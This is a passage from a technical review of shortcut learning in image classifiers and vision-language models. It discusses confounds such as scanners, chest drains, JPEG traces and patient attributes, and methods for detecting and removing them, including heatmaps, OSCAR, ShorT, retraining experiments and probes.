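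The generator may change more than the cue, because its training data has the same correlations as the classifier's. In the X-rays that He and colleagues studied, for example, pneumothorax was far more common with a drain than without, so a generator trained on them could learn that a chest without a drain usually has a fully expanded lung. If it removes the drain and also re-expands the lung, the classifier's score should fall even if the classifier does not use the drain.

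Restricting the edit to the drain reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the drain may lie across the collapsed part of the lung. A radiologist who doesn't know which images were edited can check whether the disease is still visible. Generators also leave traces in the pixels. As a control, researchers can have the generator redraw an area of the same size elsewhere in the image, without removing anything. If the score changes as much in the control as in the real test, the change is not evidence that the model relies on the drain.

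Scanner texture is harder to test this way. The edit has to cover the whole image, so a mask can't keep the anatomy unchanged. Where the same slide has been scanned on several devices, comparing those scans is safer.

### Heatmaps and unknown shortcuts

All these tests require researchers to suspect a particular cue, or at least to know which part of the image should matter. Heatmaps seem to avoid this requirement because they color each pixel by its estimated influence on the model's answer. An unexpected bright spot might therefore reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of.

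Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea with planted shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if all its scores were below 0.1.

They compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a similarity measure where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 on the normal network. The heatmaps therefore partly highlighted the tag even when the network did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

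Someone unaware of the tag might examine only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps of such images give no useful warning. Three of the four methods produced rather different heatmaps for the two networks (similarity 0.35 to 0.39), but a user without a normal network for comparison couldn't interpret the difference.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 3 among people who saw heatmaps, whether or not they had been told about possible shortcuts. It was 2 only among people who had been told and who instead used a tool that measures the influence of a concept the user names. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores*, another 2022 paper, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

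### OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces visual inspection of heatmaps with a statistical comparison. Its method, OSCAR, uses three models: the task model under test, an attribute model that predicts the suspected confound, and a baseline model trained for the same task on data where label and confound are roughly unrelated. The confound in the experiments was sex or gender, but it could also be the scanner.

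1. Compute a heatmap from each model for every test image.
2. Divide the images into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and average the heatmap within each region.
3. Rank the regions of each image from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one list of ranks per model.
5. Use linear regression to remove from the task and attribute lists whatever the baseline list can predict, and correlate what remains.

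The result is a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two lists, it equals

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB·r_AB) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²) ),

where T, A and B stand for task, attribute and baseline. Suppose the task and attribute lists each correlate at 0.5 with the baseline list. A correlation of 0.25 between them is then fully explained by the baseline, and ρ is 0. If they correlate at 0.8, ρ is about 0.73. The method also calculates how much each region contributes to ρ, which produces a map of possible shortcut regions.

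Achara and colleagues planted links between hair color and gender in face photographs, between effusion and sex in chest X-rays, and between Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the photographs and X-rays, 50 of 10,000 training images were exceptions to the link. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As they increased the exceptions to 40% of the training images, the partial correlation fell toward zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

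A probe would not have detected this change. In one network design, the probe's AUC for sex in the X-ray models was nearly the same with the strong link (0.924) as with balanced data (0.909).

The researchers also used the maps to reduce the influence of the suspected regions. For faces, this raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%, while scrambled maps left it at about 21% on average. This is good evidence that the maps marked regions the network used. For X-rays, the same network improved only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and another got slightly worse.

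OSCAR partly addresses the objection from Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody has to recognize the cue in a heatmap and the baseline model helps reduce false alarms. If heatmaps highlight a hospital tag even for a model that doesn't use it, the baseline's heatmaps should highlight it too, and the regression removes the shared pattern. OSCAR can locate an unknown cue, but only for a confound that users can name and have labels for. They also need enough balanced data to train the baseline.

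The method still depends on the heatmaps, which did not reliably reveal the blur. If scanner texture or compression affected every region equally, the method would have few differences between regions to rank. The X-ray results are only partly reassuring, because signs of sex may be spread widely but still follow the anatomy. Two models can also rely on the same region for different reasons, as with the optic disc. A high correlation for scanner would therefore be a reason to run an editing test, but it could not replace that test.

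## Experiments that alter the training data or training signal

When editing the scanner texture in an image changes a model's answers, the model may have learned to associate that texture with disease, or the texture may simply look like disease, as when scanner noise resembles cloudy lungs. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by retraining the model with a different correlation between scanner and disease, keeping everything else the same. If the model's reliance on the scanner rises and falls with the correlation, the correlation is the cause. Zech and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, training five groups of pneumonia detectors with the cases split differently between two hospitals. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* planted a shortcut to validate a detection method, and the same manipulation can show where shortcuts come from.

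### What retraining shows and what it costs

Müller and Berens trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. The AUC was 0.79 on test images with no link between sex and diagnosis, and 0.46 on test images with the link reversed. They then trained the same kind of network on the same images, but repeated the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis to weaken the link. The AUC on the reversed test set rose to 0.84. The two training runs differed only in how often each image appeared, so the correlation must have caused most of the failure. Sex can't have been the first network's only cue, because a rule based on sex alone would have an AUC of about 0.05 on the reversed set.

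Their second medical experiment used a shortcut closer to the trace a scanner leaves. The task was to find drusen, deposits under the retina, in eye scans. To imitate acquisition noise, the researchers filtered out a narrow band of fine detail from some images and linked this filter to the diagnosis. The AUC was 0.99 on unfiltered scans, so a normal test would not have revealed the shortcut. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74, although this varied widely between training runs, and rebalancing raised it to 0.90.

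All these networks were also trained to predict the confound from a separate part of the embedding. This rewarded the encoder for representing sex or the filter and may have made the shortcut easier to learn than in an ordinary classifier.

A correlation that is harmless for one confound may be strong enough to do harm for another. When Müller and Berens varied the strength of the correlation, several corrective methods already helped with sex in the X-rays at 70% to 85%, but gains for the filter appeared only at around 90%.

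Small networks like these are quick to retrain. The uncorrected ones took five or six minutes each on a single graphics processor, and the slowest corrective method took 76 minutes on the eye scans. General-purpose encoders require far more computation. For one experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained each encoder for 32 passes through 6.4 million web images, and they needed a separate encoder for every strength of correlation and every network design. Even 6.4 million images is a tiny fraction of the two billion in LAION-2B, so applying the results to the largest encoders requires some extrapolation.

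Retraining shows what a training procedure tends to produce, while tests on a finished model show how the particular network used in a hospital behaves. Networks trained on identical data from different random starting points can differ, so researchers need to train several per condition.

### ShorT

The shortcut test by Brown and colleagues, called ShorT, leaves the training images alone and changes how strongly the encoder represents a patient's age. They added a second output to their chest X-ray model, so that one part (a "head") predicted the finding and another predicted age from the same embedding. During training, each head's errors produce a gradient, which tells the encoder how to change its weights. ShorT multiplies the gradient from the age head by a factor λ before it reaches the encoder, which then follows

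g = ∇L_finding + λ·∇L_age,

where L stands for each head's prediction error. If λ is positive, the encoder learns to represent age more clearly. If λ is zero, it learns only from the finding, as in the original model. If λ is negative, the age head still tries to predict age, but the encoder changes in whatever way makes this harder, a technique known as gradient reversal.

The researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 values of λ between −0.1 and 0.1. They then froze each encoder and trained a new linear probe to predict age. The probes' errors varied widely between the two bounds described earlier, 6.4 years for a dedicated age model and 13.6 years for a constant guess. This variation matters because a correlation computed over a narrow range of encoding strengths would be unreliable.

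For each network, they also measured whether its error rates depended on age. Among patients with the finding, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from age a whether the network gives a positive answer:

log(odds of a positive answer) = b + c·a.

They did the same among patients without the finding and averaged the absolute values of the two slopes c. The result, called separation, is 0 if error rates show no steady trend with age. A separation of 0.01 means that the odds change by about 10.5% (a factor of e^0.1) per decade of age.

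The last step correlates the probe's error with separation across the networks, excluding those with an AUC below 0.8. A larger probe error means the network encodes less age information, so a negative correlation means networks that encode less of it treat ages more equally. The table gives the results for effusion (fluid around the lungs). Its AUC and separation values are for the networks without an age head.

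| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUC | Separation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 0.1 years | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The correlation was strong when the researchers planted a shortcut and absent when they removed the age difference. Probes alone could not have shown this. Networks whose age probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years encoded age about equally well, but only those trained on biased data made errors that depended on it. Their average separation was 0.038, or 47% per decade, compared with 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, for those trained on balanced data.

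Gradient reversal roughly halved the separation in the biased networks and slightly lowered their AUC. Balancing the data reduced the separation more, without lowering AUC.

### Race, acne and other findings

Brown and colleagues then applied ShorT to race, using X-rays from another collection. The task was to detect an enlarged heart, which was recorded for 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have more unequal error rates, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is positive here because the researchers measured encoding by the probe's AUC, which rises as the network encodes more information about race. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

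For acne in skin photographs, by contrast, changing the network's encoding of age had no significant effect on separation (−0.18, p = 0.07). Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older people. The training data may have included too few older people with acne, or acne may look different in them.

The acne result is only slightly weaker than the −0.22 for effusion in the original data. One falls just short of the usual significance threshold and the other just passes it, so they are weak evidence that one model has a shortcut and the other doesn't. The biased data give much stronger evidence. Results for other findings in the original X-rays were also mixed: there was no relationship for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), while for a general "abnormal" label, networks that encoded age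 more strongly were fairer, possibly because the others made too little use of age.

### What counts as a shortcut in ShorT

Age is a harder case than the scanner used because age affects disease risk. If every use of age counted as a shortcut, a model that correctly predicted more heart disease in older patients would fail the test. Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

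This definition leaves the user to decide how much improvement is enough, and the answer can depend on the test set. Training on the biased data raised the AUC from 0.882 to 0.901 on test images with the same bias, but the gain disappeared on images without it. The same reliance on age could therefore look useful or harmful, depending on the test images.

A more serious problem is that gradient reversal can damage the whole embedding. A network that guessed at random would have the same error rates at every age, so it would count as perfectly fair. Excluding networks with a low AUC reduces this risk, but in the original data, weaker age encoding was still associated with lower accuracy. The balanced data are only a partial control because separation there was already close to zero and could not fall much further.

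ShorT worked in a simulation with known answers, where researchers added colored squares to images of handwritten digits. When color and digit were weakly linked, it falsely reported a shortcut in 3 of 50 cases, about as many as its 5% threshold allows. When the link was strong, it found the shortcut in all 50 cases. Those cases were easy, though, because one color appeared on more than 90% of the images in one class and less than a quarter of those in the other.

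The method should also work for scanners, with a head that predicts the scanner and a comparison of error rates between scanners. It could help determine whether one scanner has more errors because its images are poor, which cannot be determined from error rates alone. If poor images are the cause, removing scanner information from the embedding should not close the gap.

### Natural and planted compression shortcuts

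Stojnić and colleagues used retraining to explain a finding by Ramos and colleagues, that many image encoders carry traces of cameras and file processing. They suspected that encoders learn these traces because they go with the subject of the picture. To test this, they measured three things in each encoder:

- Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear probe for a camera or processing property.
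- Semantic prediction, or recognition, is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier on ordinary ImageNet categories.
- Distraction is the change in recognition when the metadata of the comparison pictures changes.

For processing, distraction is the gap in accuracy between the positives-same and negatives-same setups described earlier. For cameras, it is the change in recall on PairCams when the wrong answers share the query's camera type.

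The first comparison used existing encoders of four designs, each trained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. Compression and category are more strongly associated in ImageNet-21k (0.067) than in ImageNet-1k (0.047). Metadata was also more predictable from the encoders trained on ImageNet-21k, and they showed more distraction. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because ImageNet-21k also has far more images and categories.

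Even if category and compression setting were unrelated, Cramér's V would be about √((r − 1)/n) when categories outnumber settings, where r is the number of categories and n the number of images. That is roughly 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, with 14 million. If the reported values are not corrected for this, both associations are weaker than they appear, though the one in ImageNet-21k is still the stronger of the two.

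The planted correlations are much better evidence. The researchers varied p, the probability that a training image got its category's JPEG setting instead of a random one. As p rose, a ResNet-50 encoded compression better, and compression interfered more with its predictions. Recognition hardly changed at low values of p and fell at high ones. In a plot of two categories from the network trained at p = 1, the embeddings grouped by compression, and the categories were almost completely mixed.

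Linking JPEG settings to categories also made resizing, camera maker and aperture easier to predict, even though the researchers had not linked these to the categories. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general, rather than learning a separate detector for JPEG.

The effect also appeared in two transformer designs, and when the researchers introduced resizing instead of compression as the artificial cue. It was stronger when they linked the cue perfectly to some categories than when they linked it partially to all of them. A single category with uniform processing may therefore deserve attention even if the average association across a dataset is low.

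The network trained at p = 0 encoded JPEG settings less than one trained on untouched ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the natural correlation has an effect. However, random recompression is also a form of augmentation, since it shows the network images of the same category with many different settings. Comparing networks trained at different values of p is cleaner because they all received recompressed images.

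### Where the trace disappears inside the network

Stojnić and colleagues probed the output of each of ResNet-50's five successive blocks. The probes already predicted metadata well after the second block and did better still after the third, whether or not the researchers had planted a shortcut. In the deeper blocks, accuracy fell for the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept rising for the one trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and categories.

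The early blocks detect edges and textures, which any vision network needs, so traces there don't indicate a shortcut. This supports probing the last layers, as Brown and colleagues did. Resizing traces followed the same pattern, even though the planted link involved only JPEG.

### Camera settings in web images

For camera settings, the researchers had to choose different photographs instead of altering them. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B have Exif tags. They sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and defined a metadata label as a combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and ISO speed. They then made three training sets of 6.4 million images:

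| Training set | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each metadata label, only its 40 most frequent topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | For each metadata label, equal numbers from every topic | 0.166 |

They trained encoders of three designs to match these images with their captions. The stronger set consistently produced more distraction and the worst recognition. The weaker set gave the best recognition and tended to give the least distraction. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern.

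Stojnić and colleagues treat distraction as the more important measure. A probe might miss the change because a camera trace could grow and affect more similarities without becoming easier for the probe to recover.

The sensitivity could also arise because the encoders are weaker. As in the test with dwarf statues, a weaker encoder usually scores right answers above wrong ones by a smaller margin, so the same trace changes more of its answers. The stronger set produced the weakest encoders, perhaps partly because it covers fewer topics for each camera setting. It is therefore plausible that camera correlations cause sensitivity, but the evidence is weaker than for JPEG, where the probe and the distraction measure agree.

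### Removing the trace

If traces in the embedding cause distraction, removing them should reduce it. Ramos and colleagues had already found that heavy augmentation reduces sensitivity in caption-trained models. Stojnić and colleagues tried augmentation on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Adding blur reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with color changes and grayscale conversion reduced both considerably.

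Their other method leaves the encoder frozen and adds one linear layer, which turns each embedding z into a new embedding f(z) of the same length. It works by adversarial training, in which two components pursue opposite goals. They first recompress ImageNet pictures with known JPEG settings and train a classifier h to predict the setting from f(z). They then freeze h and train the layer f with three goals:

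- Keep f(z) close to the original z.
- Push apart the embeddings of pictures that share a JPEG setting.
- Make h assign equal probability to every setting.

The researchers repeat the two steps ten times so that h can detect any trace that f has left and f can then remove it. Because they choose the compression themselves, they can keep it unrelated to the subject. This avoids the problem with erasing chest drains, which also removed signs of the disease.

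The table shows results for the ResNet-50. Probe accuracy and recognition are percentages, and distraction is in percentage points. Chance accuracy is 16.7% for the JPEG probe and 11.1% for the camera maker probe.

| Method | JPEG probe | Maker probe | Recognition | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
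| Augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The linear layer is the clearest evidence that the trace in the embedding causes the distraction, because the encoder and its training data stayed the same. Although trained only on JPEG settings, the layer also reduced distraction from resizing and cameras, which again suggests that these traces share features. Both methods almost eliminated JPEG distraction, but the probe still did better than chance, so a trace can remain encoded with very little effect on recognition.

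Combining the methods lowered recognition by 1.7 points. On several widely used encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the linear layer alone left recognition unchanged or slightly improved it.

Reducing sensitivity to metadata also tended to help on unusual pictures. With augmentation, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on a test set of sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions such as paintings. Augmentation could have helped for other reasons, though, since a network trained on gray images should do better on pencil drawings. This objection doesn't apply to the linear layer. Its gains on such tests were largest for the encoders most sensitive to metadata, as one would expect if the traces were the problem, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

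### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%.

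One remedy removes training images until the chosen cue no longer predicts the label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue doesn't match the car.

| Cue balanced in training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
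| Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the background removed the network's reliance on it but more than tripled the accuracy lost when the object was unusual. Balancing the object made the loss from an unusual background about four times as large. Balancing both solved most of the problem but reduced accuracy on images like those in the original training set from 97.6% to 71.1%. Both cues conflict with the car in only 0.25% of the training images, so cutting every combination to that size leaves about 1% of the data.

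A similar pattern appeared in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to every test picture reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark also raised the network's accuracy on real cartons, by 30 percentage points in the version used to compare remedies. Training against a texture shortcut increased that gain to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the six-point difference is only three pictures, which is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

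The UrbanCars result is compatible with that of Stojnić and colleagues, although they describe the two as contradictory. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are separate cues, and a network that loses one can still lower its training error by using the other. JPEG and resizing traces seem to share features, so removing one also weakens the other. The linear layer also doesn't learn from category labels, so its training doesn't reward a replacement shortcut, though a classifier trained on its output might still learn one. Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect on other metadata, not on backgrounds or watermarks, so they can't rule out that their methods strengthened visible shortcuts.

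Li and colleagues also showed that developers can avoid the trade-off when they know which cues to expect. They trained a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combined the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 96.7%.

### Why sensitive encoders detect generated images

An encoder that preserves fine pixel detail has an advantage in detecting generated images. Generators leave faint patterns in their pictures, and an encoder that discards compression traces is likely to discard these patterns too. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with the networks they had trained on planted JPEG correlations. They classified each test image as real or generated by the label of its nearest neighbor.

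The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% over 19 test sets, where guessing would give 50%. The networks trained with p = 0.5 and p = 1 did noticeably better. Since the planted correlation was the main difference among the networks, this is good evidence that metadata sensitivity and detection ability are connected. This connection may help explain why CLIP, one of the more sensitive encoders, works well for detecting generated images.

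If the real and generated test images differ in compression, as they do in GenImage, a sensitive encoder could detect generated images better for that reason alone. Developers face a trade-off, because the same sensitivity interferes with recognition.

A related experiment gave a surprising result. The researchers expected generated pictures to lack metadata traces, since no camera took them. They trained a ResNet-50 on Stable Diffusion pictures of ImageNet categories, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. It was about as sensitive as one trained on real photographs:

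| Training pictures | JPEG probe | Resizing probe | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 37.3 | 63.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Generated | 29.9 | 61.6 | 2.0 | 6.1 |

Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator imitates the traces in its training data, including their correlations with the subject. A simpler explanation is that an encoder retains fine detail unless something in training teaches it to discard that detail, as random recompression does but uniform compression does not. The experiment with planted correlations shows that an encoder becomes more sensitive to traces when they correlate with the label, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary encoder's sensitivity comes from such correlations.

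### Shortcuts learned on top of a frozen encoder

A classifier trained on an encoder's embeddings can learn a shortcut even if the encoder's training created none. Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They blended a texture into each photograph and varied the probability p that the texture matched the category. They trained linear classifiers on raw pixels and on the embeddings of six frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP.

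The table gives average results. In the conflict test, the texture belongs to a different category from the object.

| p in training | Accuracy with training-like textures | Accuracy in the conflict test | Share of conflict answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

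The encoders were the same throughout, so the change came from the classifiers alone, and probing the encoders could not have revealed it.

The steepest drop came between p = 0.75 and p = 1. Part of the reason is that a texture with exceptions is much less informative than its match rate might suggest. With K categories, the information the texture gives about the category is

I = log₂K + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1)).

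With ten categories, a shortcut that matches the label with probability p carries 0 bits of information about the label at p = 0.10, 1.72 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.32 bits at p = 1. Conflict accuracy fell by 12 points over the first 1.72 bits and by 33.5 points over the remaining 1.60, so losing the last exceptions did disproportionate harm. A modest number of exceptions in the training data can therefore limit a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

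Degrading the images did not help when the texture still predicted the category perfectly. Conflict accuracy was only 5.6%, lower than with undegraded images. Blurring a hospital's X-rays would presumably not help either if they retained a scanner trace that matched the diagnosis.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks to test whether good early training protects against later shortcuts. Networks first trained with uninformative textures scored 30.5% in the conflict test and followed the texture in 6.8% of cases. After a single pass through new data in which texture strongly predicted the category, they scored 4.7% and followed the texture in 82.7% of cases, rising to 100% after 48 passes.

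These textures are artificial and easier to see than compression or sensor noise, and the networks were fairly weak even before the second stage. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning an encoder that has been made less sensitive to metadata could quickly restore the shortcut if scanner and diagnosis are linked in the new hospital's data.

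## Image encoders inside multimodal systems

A language model that answers questions about pictures can get its visual information from a frozen encoder, as Park and colleagues' classifiers did. In the usual design, an image encoder, often a caption-trained one such as CLIP or SigLIP, divides the picture into patches and computes an embedding for each. A connector, also called an adapter or projector, turns these embeddings into vectors of the length that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors together with the question and generates an answer.

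In tests by Ramos and colleagues, caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to camera and compression traces, so these traces may well reach the connector. Whether they affect the system's answers depends on the connector, the language model and their training data.

### When the source predicts the answer

Training images for these systems include web photographs, screenshots, scanned documents, charts and images from medical archives. The files differ in ways unrelated to their content. Screenshots are often lossless files with sharp text, scans show paper grain, and most web photographs have gone through JPEG compression at least once. If a classifier can tell three collections of web photographs apart, it should separate these sources more easily.

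The questions and answers also differ between sources. Suppose a training set asks "Is this form complete?" about 1,000 scanned paper forms and 1,000 screenshots of online forms. The answer is "yes" for 80% of the scans and 20% of the screenshots, the same split as in the two-hospital example. A model that detects only paper grain would be right 80% of the time. It would also tend to answer "yes" for scanned forms that are incomplete.

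The wording of a question can also reveal an image's source. If "Is the form signed?" appears only with scans in the training set and "Has the page loaded?" only with screenshots, the model can learn the more common answer to each question without using the image. An image trace is most useful as a shortcut when the same question appears with every source. To separate the two cues, researchers can ask the questions with a blank image and see which answers stay the same.

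Image size can be an even more obvious marker. In some systems, the number and arrangement of patches depend on the size of the picture. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) had to leave one property out of a test because it changed the image size, so the patches no longer lined up between pictures. A source with unusually large images could therefore be recognizable from the number of image vectors alone. A probe that averages the vectors would miss this, so it helps to test how well the number of patches alone predicts the source.

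### Where to attach a probe

Researchers can look for a source trace at several points between the image and the answer.

| Position of the probe | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Encoder output | The encoder carries the trace |
| Connector output | The trace is available to the language model |
| Language model, image positions | The trace survives in the layer tested |
| Language model, question positions | The trace has reached the vectors that represent the question |
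| State that produces the answer | The trace is still available at the last step |

None of these results shows that the trace changes the answer. At the last two positions, a probe can also identify the source from the question's wording, so every image needs the same question.

If probe accuracy is lower at the connector's output than at the encoder's, the connector has removed the trace or made it harder for a linear probe to recover. But the vectors often have different numbers of dimensions before and after the connector, which affects how easily a probe can memorize its training examples. Running a control task at each position would show how much of the drop is due to this difference.

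Researchers also have to choose whether to probe single patches or their average. Suppose a compression trace shifts one number in each patch's embedding by 0.2 standard deviations. A probe of one patch could tell two compression settings apart with only 54% accuracy. If the noise in different patches were independent, averaging 100 patches would raise this to 84%. The real gain would be smaller because neighboring patches resemble each other. Still, a probe of single patches can easily miss a weak trace that covers the whole picture.

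Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, combined probes at two positions with a test of whether the model uses the probed information. They trained five versions of a model that generates extra vectors between the image and the answer. Training pushes these vectors to resemble the embeddings of the relevant part of the image. In the standard version, a probe predicted the correct answer option with 69.1% accuracy from the state that produces the answer, but only 32.5% from the extra vector that the model feeds back into itself.

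They then set the extra vectors to zero, added noise to them or swapped in vectors from another example. No version's accuracy on a visual search test changed by more than 4.2 points. The vectors resembled the image region as intended, but the model hardly used them. Versions whose vectors resembled the region more closely were less accurate (a correlation of −0.94). However, two of the five versions had high resemblance and low accuracy and the other three had the reverse, so the correlation rests on little more than one comparison.

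The same combination would suit a source trace if the intervention removed only the source information, as LEACE tries to do, instead of replacing a whole vector. Replacing the whole vector shows only whether the model depends on anything at that position.

### Diagrams: encoded but not answered

Yoshida and colleagues studied a case where a model gives wrong answers even though the information seems to be inside it. They drew simple diagrams of five shapes, called nodes, each labeled with a letter and connected by arrows. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with publicly available weights, about 11 properties of the diagrams. The table shows seven of these properties.

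| Property | Chance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Color of node A | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| Shape of node A | 20% | 78.4% |
| Color of the arrow between A and B | 12.5% | 80.6% |
| Whether A and B are connected | 50% | 81.2% |
| Direction of the arrow between A and B | 50% | 53.9% |
| Whether a path leads from A to B through another node | 50% | 55.9% |
| Number of arrows | 20% | 83.8% |

Three other models also did no better than chance on the direction of the arrow. This may be partly because the question offered "forward" and "backward" as answers without defining them. The question about paths was clearer but was also hard for most of the models.

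The researchers then ran linear probes on the encoder and the language model. In the encoder, probes for single-node properties and counts became more accurate in deeper layers, while probes for the arrow between two nodes stayed near chance. Accuracy was almost the same just before and after the connector, so the connector preserved most of what a linear probe could recover. Arrows became much easier to recover at the question words that name the two nodes. The language model apparently gathers this information from the image once the question specifies which nodes matter.

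A probe could recover the arrow's direction even though the model's answers were close to chance. For paths, the probe was only slightly better than chance, which is much weaker evidence of a gap between what the model encodes and what it answers.

The encoder scores near chance also need careful interpretation, because the researchers used the best position in each layer. With 200 test diagrams, a guessing probe's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of 100 independent positions would average about 59%. This figure is lower in practice because the positions are not independent and the probes could also answer "not applicable", but a score slightly above 50% is still weak evidence that a probe does better than guessing.

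### When the probe learns a shortcut

In pilot experiments, some probes reached 100% accuracy by using shortcuts of their own. For example, a probe for the color of node A could report the color of whatever patch it received. If node A is always in the same place in the test diagrams, this rule is always correct for the patch at that place, even if the embedding contains no information about which node is A. Other probes used shape or position in a similar way.

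A short calculation shows why a probe would learn this. Assume that the five nodes get their colors independently from eight options. A patch from a randomly chosen node belongs to node A one time in five. The chance that its color is the right answer is therefore

1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 0.3,

compared with 0.1 for each of the other seven colors. Reporting the local color is the best guess for a probe that can't tell the nodes apart.

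To correct this, Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of training diagrams that lacked the node or arrow in question and were labeled "not applicable". The local color is now the right answer only 15% of the time, while "not applicable" is right 50% of the time. A probe that can't identify node A will therefore learn to answer "not applicable", which is always wrong on the test diagrams because they all contain the node. The change removed the shortcut in their experiments.

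A source probe could fail in a similar way by detecting white backgrounds if most of the screenshots show documents. Adding images without a clear source wouldn't solve that problem. White backgrounds need to be equally common in the probe's training images from every source.

### Removing what the probe found

Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the positions where their probes succeeded. They replaced the vectors at those positions with an average vector and, as a control, did the same at an equal number of random positions. In the last encoder layer they tested, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than the control for node shape and 32.9 points more for arrow color. The model clearly relies on these positions, but the replacement removed everything they contained, including the letter that identifies the node.

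For the direction of the arrow the test showed nothing, because the answers were already near chance and had little room to get worse.

Probes for the number of arrows succeeded at every position in most layers, so the real test and the random control replaced exactly the same vectors. The researchers had to restrict the test to the half of the positions where the probe was most accurate, and accuracy then usually fell by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than in the control. Source traces would cause the same problem. Compression, for example, affects the whole picture, so choosing positions would be a poor way to test for it.

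Qwen3-VL-8B had the same difficulties with edited flowcharts, where its answers about arrow directions and paths were exactly at chance, so the results are less likely to be a quirk of the simple drawings. Training data may be part of the cause, because a model can often guess how a diagram is connected from its text and layout. In *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on artificial diagrams whose text and layout didn't reveal the connections, and it learned to recognize them.

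### Does a larger model rely less on shortcuts?

Most tests of complete systems concern cues that people can see. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public CLIP-type models. These models match images with text and don't generate answers, but many multimodal systems use encoders of this kind.

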